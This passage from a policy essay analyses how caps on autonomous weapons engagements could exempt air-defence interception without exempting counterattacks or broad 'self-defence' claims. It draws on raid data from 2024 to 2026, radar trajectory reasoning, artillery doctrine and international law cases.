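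The formula also assumes one engagement per object. The true number can be lower, because some weapons fail in flight, jamming stops others, and a few land harmlessly. Five of the 137 missiles fired at the UAE on the first day landed in the sea. The number can also be higher, because defenders miss and shoot again, two units may fire at the same target, and decoys take up engagements. If each object needs an average of one and a half engagements, the 7.5 seconds become 5. Counts of successful intercepts leave out misses, so they are a poor guide to how many engagements a cap has to allow.

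A person approving fire must also decide before the object arrives, even when few others are incoming. The Associated Press reports that Ukrainian drones cruise at about 150 kilometres an hour, so a drone detected 20 kilometres away would arrive in eight minutes. Ukraine's Flamingo cruise missile can reach 950 kilometres an hour, a speed at which it would cover the same distance in 76 seconds. Both times are shorter if the weapon flies low and radar detects it late.

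Drones are also getting faster. Russia sent 158 on the night of 15–16 November, 77 of them with jet engines. By the Ukrainian Air Force's count, the defenders stopped 71 percent of the jet drones and 94 percent of the others. Vivdych (2026), in *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave*, found a similar gap in the air force's data for three consecutive nights in early December. Having less time to decide may explain part of the gap, but a faster drone is also harder to hit or catch after someone has decided to fire.

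### Whether defence needs hundreds of engagements in minutes

The argument for exempting defence completely would be very strong if defenders needed hundreds of autonomous engagements within minutes. No drone raid in the table shows such a need. Even the largest raid averaged about two objects a minute across a country, and took several hours to reach a total in the hundreds.

Iran's attack of 1 October 2024 comes closest. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, October 1, 2024* (2024) judges that Iran probably meant to oversaturate the defences of central Israel, and Kasapoglu's *Israel-Iran War Enters New Stage* concludes that the salvo did saturate Israel's defences and partly evaded them. RUSI's *Iran's Missile Attack is a Challenge Israel Can't Ignore*, an early assessment, was more favourable, reporting that only a small proportion of the missiles reached their targets. If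 the Israeli military was right that it intercepted a majority, the defenders made more than 90 successful intercepts in 30 to 45 minutes. Because the missiles came in waves, the peak rate was higher than the average of four to six missiles a minute. Four equal three-minute waves would mean about 15 missiles a minute. No single battery is likely to have faced anything close to the full rate, however, because several systems made the intercepts. RUSI credits Israel's Arrow and David's Sling, and probably the American Standard Missile 3.

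The April 2024 attack had a similar peak above its five-hour average. Iran launched the slow drones first and the fast missiles much later, and some analysts told Axios that the drones may have been meant to exhaust the defence before the missiles arrived. If all 120 ballistic missiles had arrived within ten minutes, the rate would have been 12 a minute, or about six if half of them failed. Several countries also shared the engagements. According to The Jerusalem Post (2024), Israel shot down 25 of the 30 cruise missiles, and U.S. reports credited American forces with shooting down around 70 objects in all. A cap on Israeli systems alone could therefore have been set well below the number of engagements needed for the whole raid.

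The UAE's first day might come closer still, or not close at all, depending on when the missiles arrived. The 137 ballistic missiles would have arrived about one every ten and a half minutes if spread evenly over 24 hours, or about nine a minute if they all came in a single 15-minute salvo. The UAE's forces presumably have a log of the times, and a drafter who could see it could learn more from it than from all the public totals.

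So the claim has some support for ballistic missiles fired in salvos at a whole country, and much less for drones. That could change, since the Russian ministry's overnight record rose from 556 drones in mid-May 2026 to 1,336 in mid-November. As a crude extrapolation, if the record kept multiplying at that pace, raids would average more than ten drones a minute across Russia by late 2027. The most recent large raid, on the night before 3 December, was smaller. Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine hits Russia with hundreds of drones* (2026) reports 918 drones shot down. Still, a limit based on the raids of 2026 could be out of date within a year or two.

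### How much of the fire people controlled

People did much of the shooting against the large drone raids. Ukraine reported 345 drones destroyed or jammed by 18:00 on 1 April 2026, and its air force said it had used crewed aircraft, interceptor drones, jamming and ground-based defences, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian air defence downs 345 UAVs during day, 14 hits recorded* (2026). On 13 May the air command for western Ukraine said its aircraft, missile units and mobile fire groups had brought down more than 150 drones, a total given in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down 154 drones* (2026). Mobile fire groups are teams that drive to a drone's expected route and shoot at it with machine guns or small missiles. If those drones came during the ten and a half hours of the daytime wave, the command as a whole brought down one about every four minutes. Over Israel in April 2024,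 fighter aircraft shot down drones and cruise missiles, apparently with little difficulty.

A fighter pilot or a gunner chooses each target, so an engagement cap would not apply to this part of the defence. These forces cope with hundreds of drones because many crews work in parallel. This raises k in the formula, so each crew makes few decisions even when the total across the country is large.

This evidence has a large gap, though, because air forces list the weapons they used but do not publish how many engagements ran automatically or how long a person took to approve a shot. Ground-based defences may include batteries in automatic mode, and some control software is becoming more capable. Zvezda mentions a layered Russian system for protecting individual sites whose control software has "elements of artificial intelligence", but does not explain whether the software can open fire. The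 raids show that people can control a great deal of defensive fire against slow drones, but the share they did control is unknown.

For ballistic missiles, the evidence points towards automation. Patriot crews switched to automatic mode for Scuds in 1991, and the 7.5-second example suggests why they might do so again. An officer who needs 15 seconds per approval can handle four missiles a minute. If eight arrive each minute for 15 minutes, the officer can decide on only 60 of the 120. The officer might be able to delay a decision on a drone that circles or approaches slowly, but not on a ballistic missile. At the even-split rate of one missile every 45 seconds, the same officer could easily keep up. Human approval may therefore be workable at nine of the ten batteries and unworkable at the tenth, and nobody can be sure beforehand which battery that will be.

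### Interceptor drones and automatic guidance

An interceptor drone is a small aircraft that rams an incoming drone or explodes next to it. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said that interceptors brought down more than 30 percent of the incoming drones in the May 2026 raid and that their share was rising, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses held against 1,500-strong saturation drone attack*. By the air force's figures, that is more than 400 drones in a day.

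In the basic version, a pilot steers the interceptor through a video link all the way to the target. With automatic guidance, the pilot selects a target and the software flies the last part of the chase. That attack would not count towards a cap, because a person selected the target. If the crew launched the interceptor towards a sector and let the software attack whatever it recognised as a hostile drone, each attack would count. These last two modes may differ only in a software setting, so a rule has to refer to whether a person or the software selects the target, not to the model of drone.

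Automatic guidance can also reduce the need for autonomous selection. If a pilot spends ten minutes on each successful interception, 430 interceptions take about 72 hours of flying, or three pilots working around the clock for a day. A real defence needs many times more pilots, because the drones arrive in bunches over a large country and many chases fail. If automatic guidance cut the pilot's part to two minutes, the same pilots could handle up to five times as many drones while still choosing every target themselves. For slow drones, that may give defenders most of the speed they want without an exemption.

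### Whether interceptors ran short first

A battery's supply of missiles also limits its engagements, regardless of the rule. Suppose that the battery facing 120 ballistic missiles has 64 interceptors loaded and fires two at each target, as U.S. Army units do in salvo fire. At one engagement every 7.5 seconds, it runs out after four minutes, having engaged 32 missiles and left 88 unengaged. If an officer takes 15 seconds to approve each engagement, the battery still engages 32 missiles, but over eight minutes. Human approval here changes only which missiles the battery engages, and it might help if the officer saves interceptors for missiles heading for a city. A cap above 32 would have no effect until the crew reloaded.

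Approval leads to deaths when the battery ends the raid with interceptors it could have used if decisions had been faster. If the same battery had carried 240 interceptors, enough for all 120 missiles, the 15-second approval would have left half the interceptors unfired. For each type of battery, a drafter should therefore compare how many targets its loaded interceptors can cover with how many a person can approve before the raid ends. The smaller number is the most targets the battery can engage. Guns, interceptor drones and other cheap defences with plenty of ammunition are more likely to run short of decision time.

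Actual interceptor shortages are poorly documented. After the October 2024 attack, Modern War Institute called the production of interceptors for medium-range ballistic missiles the bottleneck in Israel's continued defence. That judgement concerned a long contest with Iran and does not establish that any Israeli battery ran out of interceptors during the attack. Demand can grow quickly, as it did in the UAE. *Iran conflict 2026* (Barton, 2026) reports that by 31 March 2026 the UAE's defence ministry had counted 433 ballistic missiles, 1,977 drones and 19 cruise missiles engaged since the war began. At two interceptors per ballistic missile, the UAE would have used 866 in 32 days on ballistic missiles alone.

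The UAE's forces still reported engaging between 8 and 20 ballistic missiles a day at the end of March, so they had evidently not run out of interceptors after a month. But "engaged" is a weaker claim than "intercepted", the word used in the ministry's first announcements, and the totals do not show whether crews had begun firing one interceptor where they had earlier fired two. The attacks had also become smaller. According to official totals collected in Mills's *Factbox-Iranian missiles and drones fired at Gulf countries* (2026), the UAE detected 186 ballistic missiles in the first four days, more than two-fifths of the total up to 31 March. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iranian Ballistic Missiles, Cruise Missiles, and Drones Launched* (2026) attributes the decline up to mid-March to U.S. and Israeli operations against Iran's ability to retaliate. The interceptors may have lasted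 partly because other forces were counterattacking.

Ukraine's results fit either explanation. In the September 2025 raid, the defenders reported stopping 92 percent of the drones, but only four of nine cruise missiles and none of four ballistic missiles. On the night of 14 May 2026, they reported stopping 29 of 35 cruise missiles, 12 of 18 ballistic missiles and none of three Kinzhal air-launched ballistic missiles, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Main strike on Kyiv* (2026). Beskrestnov said that missiles did most of the damage in that attack. Ballistic missiles leave the least time for a decision, but few types of interceptor can stop them, and those are scarce. A missile or drone may also get through because the defence fired and missed.

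Air forces could settle much of this from their own records. For each attacking weapon that got through, they would need to know when the radar first tracked it, when a person or a computer decided to fire, and how many suitable interceptors the battery had left. If most got through while the battery had interceptors ready but was waiting for approval to fire, that is good evidence for a looser limit. A looser limit would not have helped if the battery had already run out of interceptors.

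## Separating interception from counterattack

A defender that is running out of interceptors has a strong reason to attack launchers instead, since a destroyed launcher can't fire again. If a defensive exemption also covers those attacks, an autonomous system could strike inside another country without the strike counting towards the cap. The exemption therefore needs to distinguish interception, which stops a weapon already on its way, from counterattack, which uses force against the launcher, radar, aircraft, base or command behind it. Classing launcher strikes as counterattacks makes them count towards the cap but doesn't prohibit them.

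Military doctrine distinguishes interception from counterattack clearly in some places and less clearly in others. *Countering Air and Missile Threats*, a note from the Federation of American Scientists, summarises 2007 U.S. joint doctrine, in which offensive counterair destroys weapons before the enemy can use them and defensive counterair intercepts weapons in use. But the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair* treats both as parts of one mission, which includes destroying missiles "before, during, and after launch". A drafter who exempts "counterair" without defining it would accidentally exempt strikes on launchers.

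### Four tests

The most natural test is whether the force hits a weapon in flight or the thing that launched it. Radar gives a machine good evidence for this. An object falling along an arc at several times the speed of sound is not a truck or an airliner, and *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats using Radars* (2022) lists classification among the uses of an estimated flight path. The test gives the wrong answer for a drone that drops a grenade and flies home. The drone is a launcher, so shooting it down is a counterattack on a strict reading, although the soldiers underneath would see little difference from stopping a missile.

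A drafter could instead limit the exemption to targets with nobody aboard. This test would track the risk of escalation fairly well if governments react more strongly to losing a crew than to losing a drone. But radar doesn't normally show whether an aircraft or vehicle has people inside. The machine has to infer this from the type of object, its behaviour and any identification signal, which is easy for a ballistic missile and hard for a drone the size of a light aircraft. The test would also exempt a strike on a remotely operated launcher parked in another country, because nobody is in it.

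Where the force lands is easier to compute. The system has its own position and its weapon's range, and it can compare the predicted point of impact with a map, unless someone is jamming its satellite navigation. Exempting all force that lands on the defender's own territory would keep unapproved strikes out of neighbouring countries, but it would also let the system fire at any suspicious truck at home, and a delivery van can look like a hidden launcher. Even interception over home soil does some harm. Early in the 2026 war, debris from intercepted missiles started fires at Dubai's Jebel Ali port, according to Axios' *UAE considers striking Iranian missile sites as regional war spreads*.

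Another test is whether the threat is already under way. Sensors can detect a launch, but before it there are only signs, such as a raised launcher or a radar that has switched from searching to tracking, and these also appear in exercises. The test fails for a launcher that has just fired, because the attack is under way but destroying the launcher would not stop the missile it fired. A better test is whether the shot can stop the incoming weapon.

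### Six cases

| Target | A weapon in flight? | People aboard? | Where the force would land | Threat under way? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell in flight | Yes | No | Usually near the defended area | Yes | Interception |
| One-way drone circling before it attacks | Yes | No | Wherever it circles | Launched, but not yet diving | Interception if inside a defended zone |
| Bomber yet to release its missiles | No | Yes | Often outside the defender's territory | Arguably | Counterattack |
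| Radar guiding a missile | No | Often a crew nearby | Usually enemy territory | Yes | Counterattack |
| Launcher that has just fired | No | Usually a crew | Usually enemy territory | Yes for the first missile, unknown for the next | Counterattack |
| Launcher about to fire | No | Usually a crew | Usually enemy territory | No | Counterattack |

Only the shell passes every test easily. A one-way drone can circle until it finds a target, and no sensor can establish when it will dive. This uncertainty hardly matters inside the defended zone, because the drone is uncrewed and already close enough to kill. At 150 kilometres an hour, a drone circling 50 kilometres away needs 20 minutes to arrive, so a person has time to decide whether to fire.

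A bomber carrying six missiles is a more tempting target than a single missile, because one shot might destroy all six. But the bomber has a crew, and it may still turn back. If a radar detects it 150 kilometres from its release point and it flies at 250 metres a second, an officer has ten minutes to decide whether to fire before it can launch.

The radar is the hardest case, because some missiles need guidance from the ground and destroying the radar could stop one in flight, but there is seldom time to do so. If the incoming missile is 30 seconds away and the radar is 40 kilometres away, a defending missile that flies at 1,000 metres a second arrives ten seconds too late. Jamming takes effect almost at once, so a rule could treat jamming the radar more leniently than bombing it. Radars are also among the first targets in an air campaign. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) describes how Israel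 destroyed Iranian early-warning radars in its opening strikes of June 2025 and quickly gained control of the air. *Six key takeaways about Iran's missiles, two months into the war* (Breaking Defense, 2026), by the missile-defence specialist Ralph Savelsberg, describes how Iran also hit radars in Qatar and Jordan in 2026. An exemption for strikes on "radars supporting an attack" could cover all of these strikes.

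The U.S. Army's *ATP 3-09.12* (2015), a manual on locating enemy artillery, separates reactive from proactive counterfire. Reactive counterfire hits weapons that have already fired, while proactive counterfire, which the manual calls "nothing more than targeting", hits them before they fire. The manual's target list includes guns, rocket launchers, ammunition stores, airfields and communications. If an exemption covered strikes on launchers about to fire, it would therefore be hard to exclude strikes on the depots that supply them.

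A clause that sorts the cases in this way might read:

> Interception means force against a missile, shell, bomb or uncrewed aircraft that is in flight and either inside a defended zone or on course to enter it. All other force counts towards the cap, including force against whatever launched, carried or guided the weapon.

The grenade-dropping drone now falls under interception, but the bomber doesn't. Commanders would draw the defended zone beforehand. The wording still exempts shooting down a missile just after launch, over enemy territory, so a drafter may also want to limit where interception can happen.

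### How a radar finds the launcher

A defence has to predict where a projectile will land before deciding whether to shoot at it. Batteries of Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, detect projectiles soon after launch and calculate their path and target, according to DW. Running the same calculation backwards gives the launch point.

For an unpowered shell the mathematics is short. Ignore air resistance, which a real radar's software has to model, and assume flat ground. If the shell is at height *h* and rising at speed *v*, its height *t* seconds later is *h* + *vt* − *gt*²/2, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 10 metres per second squared. Setting the height to zero gives two answers:

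*t* = (*v* ± √(*v*² + 2*gh*)) / *g*

Solving a shell's trajectory for the times when it is at ground level gives two answers, a negative one for the launch and a positive one for the impact. Suppose a radar detects a mortar shell 500 metres above the ground, rising at 100 metres a second and travelling horizontally at the same speed. The shell left the ground about 4 seconds earlier and 410 metres back, and will land about 24 seconds later and 2,400 metres ahead. If the radar misjudges the horizontal speed by 1 metre a second, the launch point is wrong by 4 metres and the impact point by 24. A radar that detects a shell early can therefore locate the weapon that fired it more precisely than the point where the shell will land.

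In a U.S. test of the Q-53, a truck-mounted radar that tracks shells and rockets, the radar located the firing point within the required error in most conditions but was less accurate for artillery firing in volleys (Department of Defense, *IOT&E Report on the AN/TPQ-53 Counterfire Radar*). Automatic counter-fire would therefore be less precise in the bombardments where commanders most want it. Drones and cruise missiles can turn in flight, so their path may not lead back to the launcher. Even a correct launch point doesn't identify who fired the weapon or on whose orders.

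The same radar can support both interception and counterattack. According to *Q-53 Counterfire Target Acquisition Radar* (2015), by the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, artillery units use the Q-53 to aim at enemy guns and air defenders use it to engage incoming rounds. Lockheed Martin's *Q-53 Brochure* advertises links to both branches' command systems. A rule therefore can't separate interception from counterattack by type of radar, but it can restrict the use of the launch points the radar calculates. It could let the radar send a launch point to a person or a warning system, and count as a counterattack any attack in which software uses that location to choose a target and fire.

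### Where people decide

Decades ago, armies automated much of the process between detecting enemy fire by radar and firing back. *Target Acquisition and IEW Systems*, part of an older U.S. manual, describes how this worked for two earlier radars. A commander marks a "critical friendly zone" around something worth protecting, such as a landing zone. When the radar's computer predicts that an enemy round will land there, it sends an immediate call for fire on the weapon that fired the round. The radar operator can override the message, much as the operator of an air-defence battery in automatic mode can veto an interception. Commanders can also mark a "censor zone", and the radar ignores all fire from within it.

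A call for fire goes to AFATDS, the U.S. Army's artillery command system, which matches targets with weapons. Boutelle and Filak (1996) explain that users choose the points at which the process must wait for a human decision, or let missions that meet set criteria proceed without one. They wrote that the system could match weapons to targets such as Scud missiles in seconds, without human intervention. Boutelle managed the project, so they may overstate what the system could do in the field. In an example from ALSSA, which publishes procedures for the U.S. military services, AFATDS shows an amber warning when a missile's path would cross an air corridor, and the operator has to approve the mission.

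Later manuals allow a shorter path. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Tactics, Techniques, And Procedures for Field Artillery Target Acquisition* (2002) lets a sensor pass important targets directly to a firing unit if the ground forces commander authorises it. The U.S. Army manual of 2015 calls such a link a "quickfire channel", through which the radar can send locations straight to a battery's computer. The Army manual still requires "clearance of fires", the checks a unit makes before shooting, but these mainly protect friendly troops and aircraft, so an officer can complete them correctly without considering whether the shot will widen the war.

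None of these manuals describes a gun that fires without its crew. People draw the zones, set the criteria, may veto the decision, authorize firing and operate the gun, though only some of them make decisions about the particular target. Forces may use stricter or looser settings today than the manuals suggest.

In Israel, a radar battalion finds launch points, predicts impacts, warns people to take cover and passes coordinates to fire centres, which decide whether to strike, according to its commander in *How an Artillery Unit Stopped a Swarm of Iranian Drones*, published by the radar's maker, IAI. With Trophy, an Israeli system that shoots down rockets fired at tanks, the same vehicle can locate the attacker and fire back. Trophy locates the shooter while intercepting the rocket and can turn the tank's main gun or sights towards it, according to *DRS and Rafael Propose New Tank Active Protection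 System to Army* (2014). The crew can then identify the shooter, open fire or call for artillery. If an army changed only the software so that it also fired the gun, a machine built for interception would carry out counterattacks.

### How two systems could answer each other

Suppose armies A and B face each other across a border, and both have removed the remaining human steps from returning fire. Each has a radar, several batteries and protected zones around its own positions, and each fires back 20 seconds after a shot. A militia on B's side fires one mortar shell at one of A's outposts.

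- At 20 seconds, before the shell has landed, A's battery fires at the launch point, which lies beside one of B's positions.
- At 40 seconds, B's system has traced those shells to A's battery and fires at it.
- At 60 seconds, A fires at the battery that B has just used, and at 80 seconds B replies.

After two minutes the two armies have fired back six times in total, each time at a weapon that had actually fired, and neither army started the exchange. If two batteries fired back at each launch point, the number of batteries firing would double every 20 seconds until one side ran out of batteries or ammunition.

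If A is capped at two counterattacks, it fires at 20 and 60 seconds and then waits for an officer. B replies at 80 seconds and then has nothing further to answer, so the exchange stops even though B has no cap. A cannot answer B's last reply without the officer, but if interception is exempt, A can still shoot down B's shells. This is a good argument for an asymmetric cap, because an interceptor that bursts in the air normally gives B's system no new attack to answer. But the argument assumes that B's system only replies, and a cap on A would not stop an enemy that had decided to keep attacking.

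Such an exchange between machines is still hypothetical. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* describes a fictional war in which automated policies counterattack too zealously and leaders who want to reverse the process look weak to their own people. Real exchanges have escalated with people in charge. In July 2026, the United States struck Iran over attacks on tankers, and Iran said it had responded with missiles and drones against U.S. military sites in Bahrain and Kuwait, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran targets sites in Bahrain, Kuwait after wave of US strikes* (2026). A week later, The National's *US hits 'missile launch sites' on Iranian-occupied Greater Tunb island* (2026) reported that the United States was bombing Iran for a fifth consecutive day and hitting what it called missile launch sites. A cap wouldn't have prevented that escalation and could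 only keep a similar one from happening within minutes.

### The argument over striking launchers

An executive of Rafael, Trophy's maker, gave Breaking Defense the military case for counterattack in 2018: "If you are only protecting yourself, the enemy will continue shooting at you." Launchers reload, and interceptors are scarce. If a launcher would fire ten missiles over a war and the defence uses two interceptors on each missile, destroying the launcher after its first shot saves eighteen interceptors. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* calls it unsurprising that Israel attacked Iranian launchers and missile bases before launch in June 2025, given the prospect of larger and more reliable salvos.

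The 2026 war showed how quickly defenders can use up their interceptors. Israel and its allies stopped almost 90 percent of about 650 medium-range missiles, Savelsberg writes, but CSIS research suggests that the United States used more than half of its THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at high altitude. Israel estimated that Iran had about 1,000 medium-range missiles left. RUSI judged that long-range interceptors were close to running out, even after Iran's daily attacks had fallen by 80 to 90 percent.

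It is less certain how much of that fall came from hitting launchers. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that by the fourteenth day Iran's launches had dropped by up to 95 percent for drones and 90 percent for missiles, and that CSIS credited strikes on launchers, stockpiles and command structures. FDD's *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026) estimates that Iran lost about half its launchers and so fired more slowly. FDD is a Washington think tank that sees a strong case for more strikes on Iran's missile sites. Savelsberg offers other explanations, including that Iran was saving missiles and that attacks on its leaders had disrupted coordination.

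Drone launches fell at least as steeply as missile launches, which also suggests that hunting launchers was not the whole cause of the decline. Drone launchers are harder to find than ballistic missile launchers because a crew can launch a Shahed, Iran's one-way attack drone, from a rail on a pickup truck and drive off, as Fox News explains. The strikes did not end the threat. JINSA's *Iran’s Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out* argued that each day of firing exposed more launchers to attack, but ballistic missile launches at Gulf targets levelled off for a time at about 21 a day, according to The Express Tribune (2026), and Iran was still firing in July.

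The reply to the military case is that caps are meant to slow strikes on launchers. Such a strike usually lands on the other side's territory, often kills a crew, and gives the other side a new attack to answer. The gains of 2026 also don't show that machines need to decide on these strikes without human approval. U.S. forces settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, a pace that Small Wars Journal links to aircraft maintenance, crew rest and the time needed to develop targets. That is one target every three to five minutes across the whole campaign, which is slow enough for people to approve each one.

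Waiting for approval can give a mobile launcher time to escape. Suppose the crew needs five minutes to leave and the defender's rocket takes 90 seconds to arrive. If an officer spends a minute deciding, the rocket still arrives two and a half minutes before the crew can leave. If the crew needs only two minutes, the same delay lets the launcher escape and fire again. A cap above zero allows a few immediate counterattacks, and a government already at war can raise it.

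The case for keeping a person involved is strongest when a state is not yet fighting. In early March 2026 the United Arab Emirates was considering strikes on Iranian missile sites, which a source described to Axios as "active defensive measures". JNS's *UAE pounded Iran with dozens of airstrikes during war* cites a later Wall Street Journal report that the country had carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran, beginning in the early days of the war. One reported target was an oil refinery, though the news agency AFP could not verify that attack, according to The New Arab's *UAE attacked Iran last month*. Such strikes can bring a country into a war, whether or not self-defence permits them, and an exemption that covered them would leave the decision to enter a war to a battery's software.

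## Preventing offensive action from being labelled self-defence

An exemption for "self-defence" would be much wider than one for interception. Governments describe most of their uses of force as self-defence, sincerely or not. The term can refer to a state resisting an attack, a unit protecting itself from whoever threatens it, or an uncrewed machine protecting itself. Each meaning covers uses of force other than stopping an incoming missile.

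### What "self-defence" can mean

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other, but Article 51 preserves their right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The right may be individual or collective, so one state may help another that is under attack. It can justify a whole war, including strikes on ships and factories. A cap that exempted "action under Article 51" would stop restraining a government as soon as that government claimed the right. *The Best Available Self-Defense* (Khachatryan, 2026) points out that both the United States and Iran claimed it in the 2026 war. Yet nobody has a right of self-defence against lawful self-defence.

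A unit's right to defend itself comes from its rules of engagement. The U.S. standing rules, quoted in *Drones and the Standing Rules of Engagement Regarding Self-Defense* (Lin, 2016), give commanders an "inherent right and obligation" to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* (Corn, 2016) explains that a hostile act is an attack or other use of force, including force that directly impedes the unit's mission, and that hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. If a cap on autonomous weapons used these definitions for its defensive exemption, it would exempt fire at many things that are not weapons in flight. A truck or a radar can appear to show hostile intent, and a fishing boat that rams a patrol vessel is using force to impede its mission.

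Corn, a U.S. Army lawyer who worked on a revision of the rules, thinks they wrongly derive a unit's right to defend itself from Article 51. A platoon that fights off bandits at a food distribution point is defending itself, even though nobody has attacked the United States. He also warns that an absolute duty to defend their units could lead commanders to make the decision to start hostilities, which belongs to the state. An exemption for autonomous weapons written in the same terms would leave that decision to software.

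It is less clear whether an uncrewed machine has a similar right. Lin notes that a crewed aircraft may be allowed to destroy an anti-aircraft radar that has locked on to it, and asks, without answering, whether the operator of an armed drone could do the same. *The Problematic Nexus*, a paper on uncrewed combat aircraft, has a section headed "No Inherent Right to Self-Defense". Even so, some weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles have been exempt from senior review under the U.S. directive since 2023. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work" in that exemption. He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them, even though tanks usually have people inside.

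Lin's drone would become an offensive weapon if it were programmed to destroy every radar that locked onto it. It would then behave much like the Harpy, an Israeli drone that *AWS, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020) describes as built to search for and destroy enemy radars.

There is some case for letting uncrewed systems defend themselves, since an enemy can otherwise destroy them cheaply, and some carry sensors that protect people. But the loss of a machine is easier to settle peacefully than the loss of a life. In an incident that Schmitt and Goddard discuss, China seized a U.S. Navy drone in the South China Sea in December 2016 and returned it within days. If the drone had fired on the Chinese sailors, the two governments would have been arguing about deaths. CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* also attributes a lower risk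 of escalation to uncrewed aircraft, an advantage that is lost if a drone kills people to protect itself.

The table compares clauses based on these meanings with the interception clause proposed earlier, which covers only weapons and uncrewed aircraft in flight that are inside a defended zone or on course to enter it.

| Target | "Self-defence under Article 51" | "Unit self-defence" | "Defence of uncrewed systems" | "Interception" |
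|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile about to hit an airfield | Exempt | Exempt | Counts, unless it threatens an uncrewed system | Exempt |
| Radar that has locked on to a patrol drone | Exempt if the government claims an armed attack | Arguably exempt | Exempt | Counts |
| Armed man in a street | Exempt if the government claims an armed attack | Exempt if commanders treat carrying a weapon as hostile intent | Counts if the clause permits only equipment as a target | Counts |
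| Missile factory | Exempt if the government claims an armed attack | Counts | Counts | Counts |

### The legal tests

Lawyers discussing self-defence usually begin with the Caroline, an American steamer that Canadian rebels had been using to cross the border. British forces burned it on the U.S. side of the Niagara River on 29 December 1837. The lieutenant-governor of Upper Canada called its destruction a necessary measure of self-defence, according to *The case of Alexander McLeod*. Daniel Webster, the U.S. secretary of state, later replied that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its force was neither unreasonable nor excessive. The modern tests follow this correspondence. They require that an attack has happened or is imminent, that only force will deal with it (necessity), and that the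 response goes no further than dealing with the attack requires (proportionality).

Webster's phrase "no moment for deliberation" suits a cap well. A missile 30 seconds away leaves no such moment, which is also the reason to let a machine fire without human approval. If an officer has ten minutes to decide about a bomber, shooting it down may still be lawful, but there is little reason to skip the approval.

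The International Court of Justice (1986) applied the tests in *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*. The United States had supported rebels in Nicaragua and mined its ports, and said it was defending El Salvador. The Court rejected this by twelve votes to three. It distinguished the "most grave" uses of force, which amount to an armed attack, from lesser ones, which do not give the victim a right of self-defence. The United States had also complained of Nicaragua's military build-up, but the Court refused to rule on this because no general rule limits how heavily a state may arm itself.

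The U.S. government does not accept the "most grave" threshold and, as Corn notes, treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack. SCSPI's *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, from a Chinese think tank, objects that this makes self-defence easier to claim. An exemption tied to "armed attack" would therefore apply at different levels of force for different armies.

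The facts of the International Court of Justice's *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003) are closer to the problem of automatic retaliation. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker flying the U.S. flag, and three days later the U.S. Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms. In April 1988 a mine damaged a U.S. warship, and four days later the Navy destroyed more platforms, along with two Iranian frigates. The United States called both responses self-defence.

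The International Court of Justice (2003) disagreed on almost every point. It put the burden of proof on the United States and found that neither the missile nor the mine had been conclusively traced to Iran, despite satellite images, expert reports and matching serial numbers on other mines. It held that the requirement of necessity is "strict and objective" and leaves no room for a government's discretion. The Court doubted that the platforms were necessary targets, partly because the United States had never complained about military activity on them and had attacked one as a "target of opportunity". It also judged proportionality by the whole 1988 operation, so a state could not justify each strike separately. Counting each shot as a justified reply in software would repeat the mistake the Court was guarding against, whereas enforcing a cap at least requires a running total.

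William Taft, then the State Department's legal adviser, argued in 2004 that a fair test of proportionality should consider whether the latest attack belonged to a series, what the victim had already done to deter further attacks, and how much force would deter them. His argument is reasonable, because an enemy could otherwise keep each attack just small enough to avoid a serious reply. But an air-defence computer cannot make the political and intelligence judgement of whether a series of attacks is continuing.

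### How early a state may act

The oldest dispute about Article 51 is whether a state must wait to be attacked before using force in self-defence. Some scholars, whose view Lee (2022) summarises, take "if an armed attack occurs" literally and reject any earlier use of force. The United States and other governments accept anticipatory self-defence, meaning force against an attack that is imminent. Preventive self-defence would also allow force against a danger that may develop later. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the United States joined a unanimous Security Council in condemning the attack and said that another state's capacity to do harm was not a sufficient reason for defensive force.

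The case for acting early is that waiting can make defence impossible. The US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) argues that a state can't reasonably be expected to wait until a hostile government has a nuclear missile ready to launch, because the last chance to act effectively may come before that government has the weapon. Critics answer that this reasoning could justify a war over almost any rival's arsenal.

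Drafters of a cap do not need to settle this dispute if the exemption covers only interception. Even the strict reading of Article 51 should allow a state to shoot down a missile already fired at it. The dispute is about force used before a launch, and such force counts towards the cap under the interception clause, whether or not it is lawful.

### The claims made for the 2026 war

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) justified the US strikes as both individual self-defence and collective self-defence of Israel, partly on the grounds that Iran had greatly expanded missile production to overwhelm regional air defences. The United States thus used the fear of saturation attacks, which is also an argument for exempting interception from limits on autonomous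 weapons, to help justify attacking first.

In its longer statement of 21 April, the State Department argued instead that the United States and Israel were already in an armed conflict with Iran, and had been since June 2025 at the latest, so they did not have to show that a new attack was imminent. It cited Iran's missile and drone attacks on Israel in April and October 2024, and more than 100 attacks by Iranian forces and their partners on U.S. personnel and facilities in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024. On this view, the June 2025 ceasefire was a pause for negotiations, and a government that tries diplomacy should not lose its right of self-defence when the talks fail.

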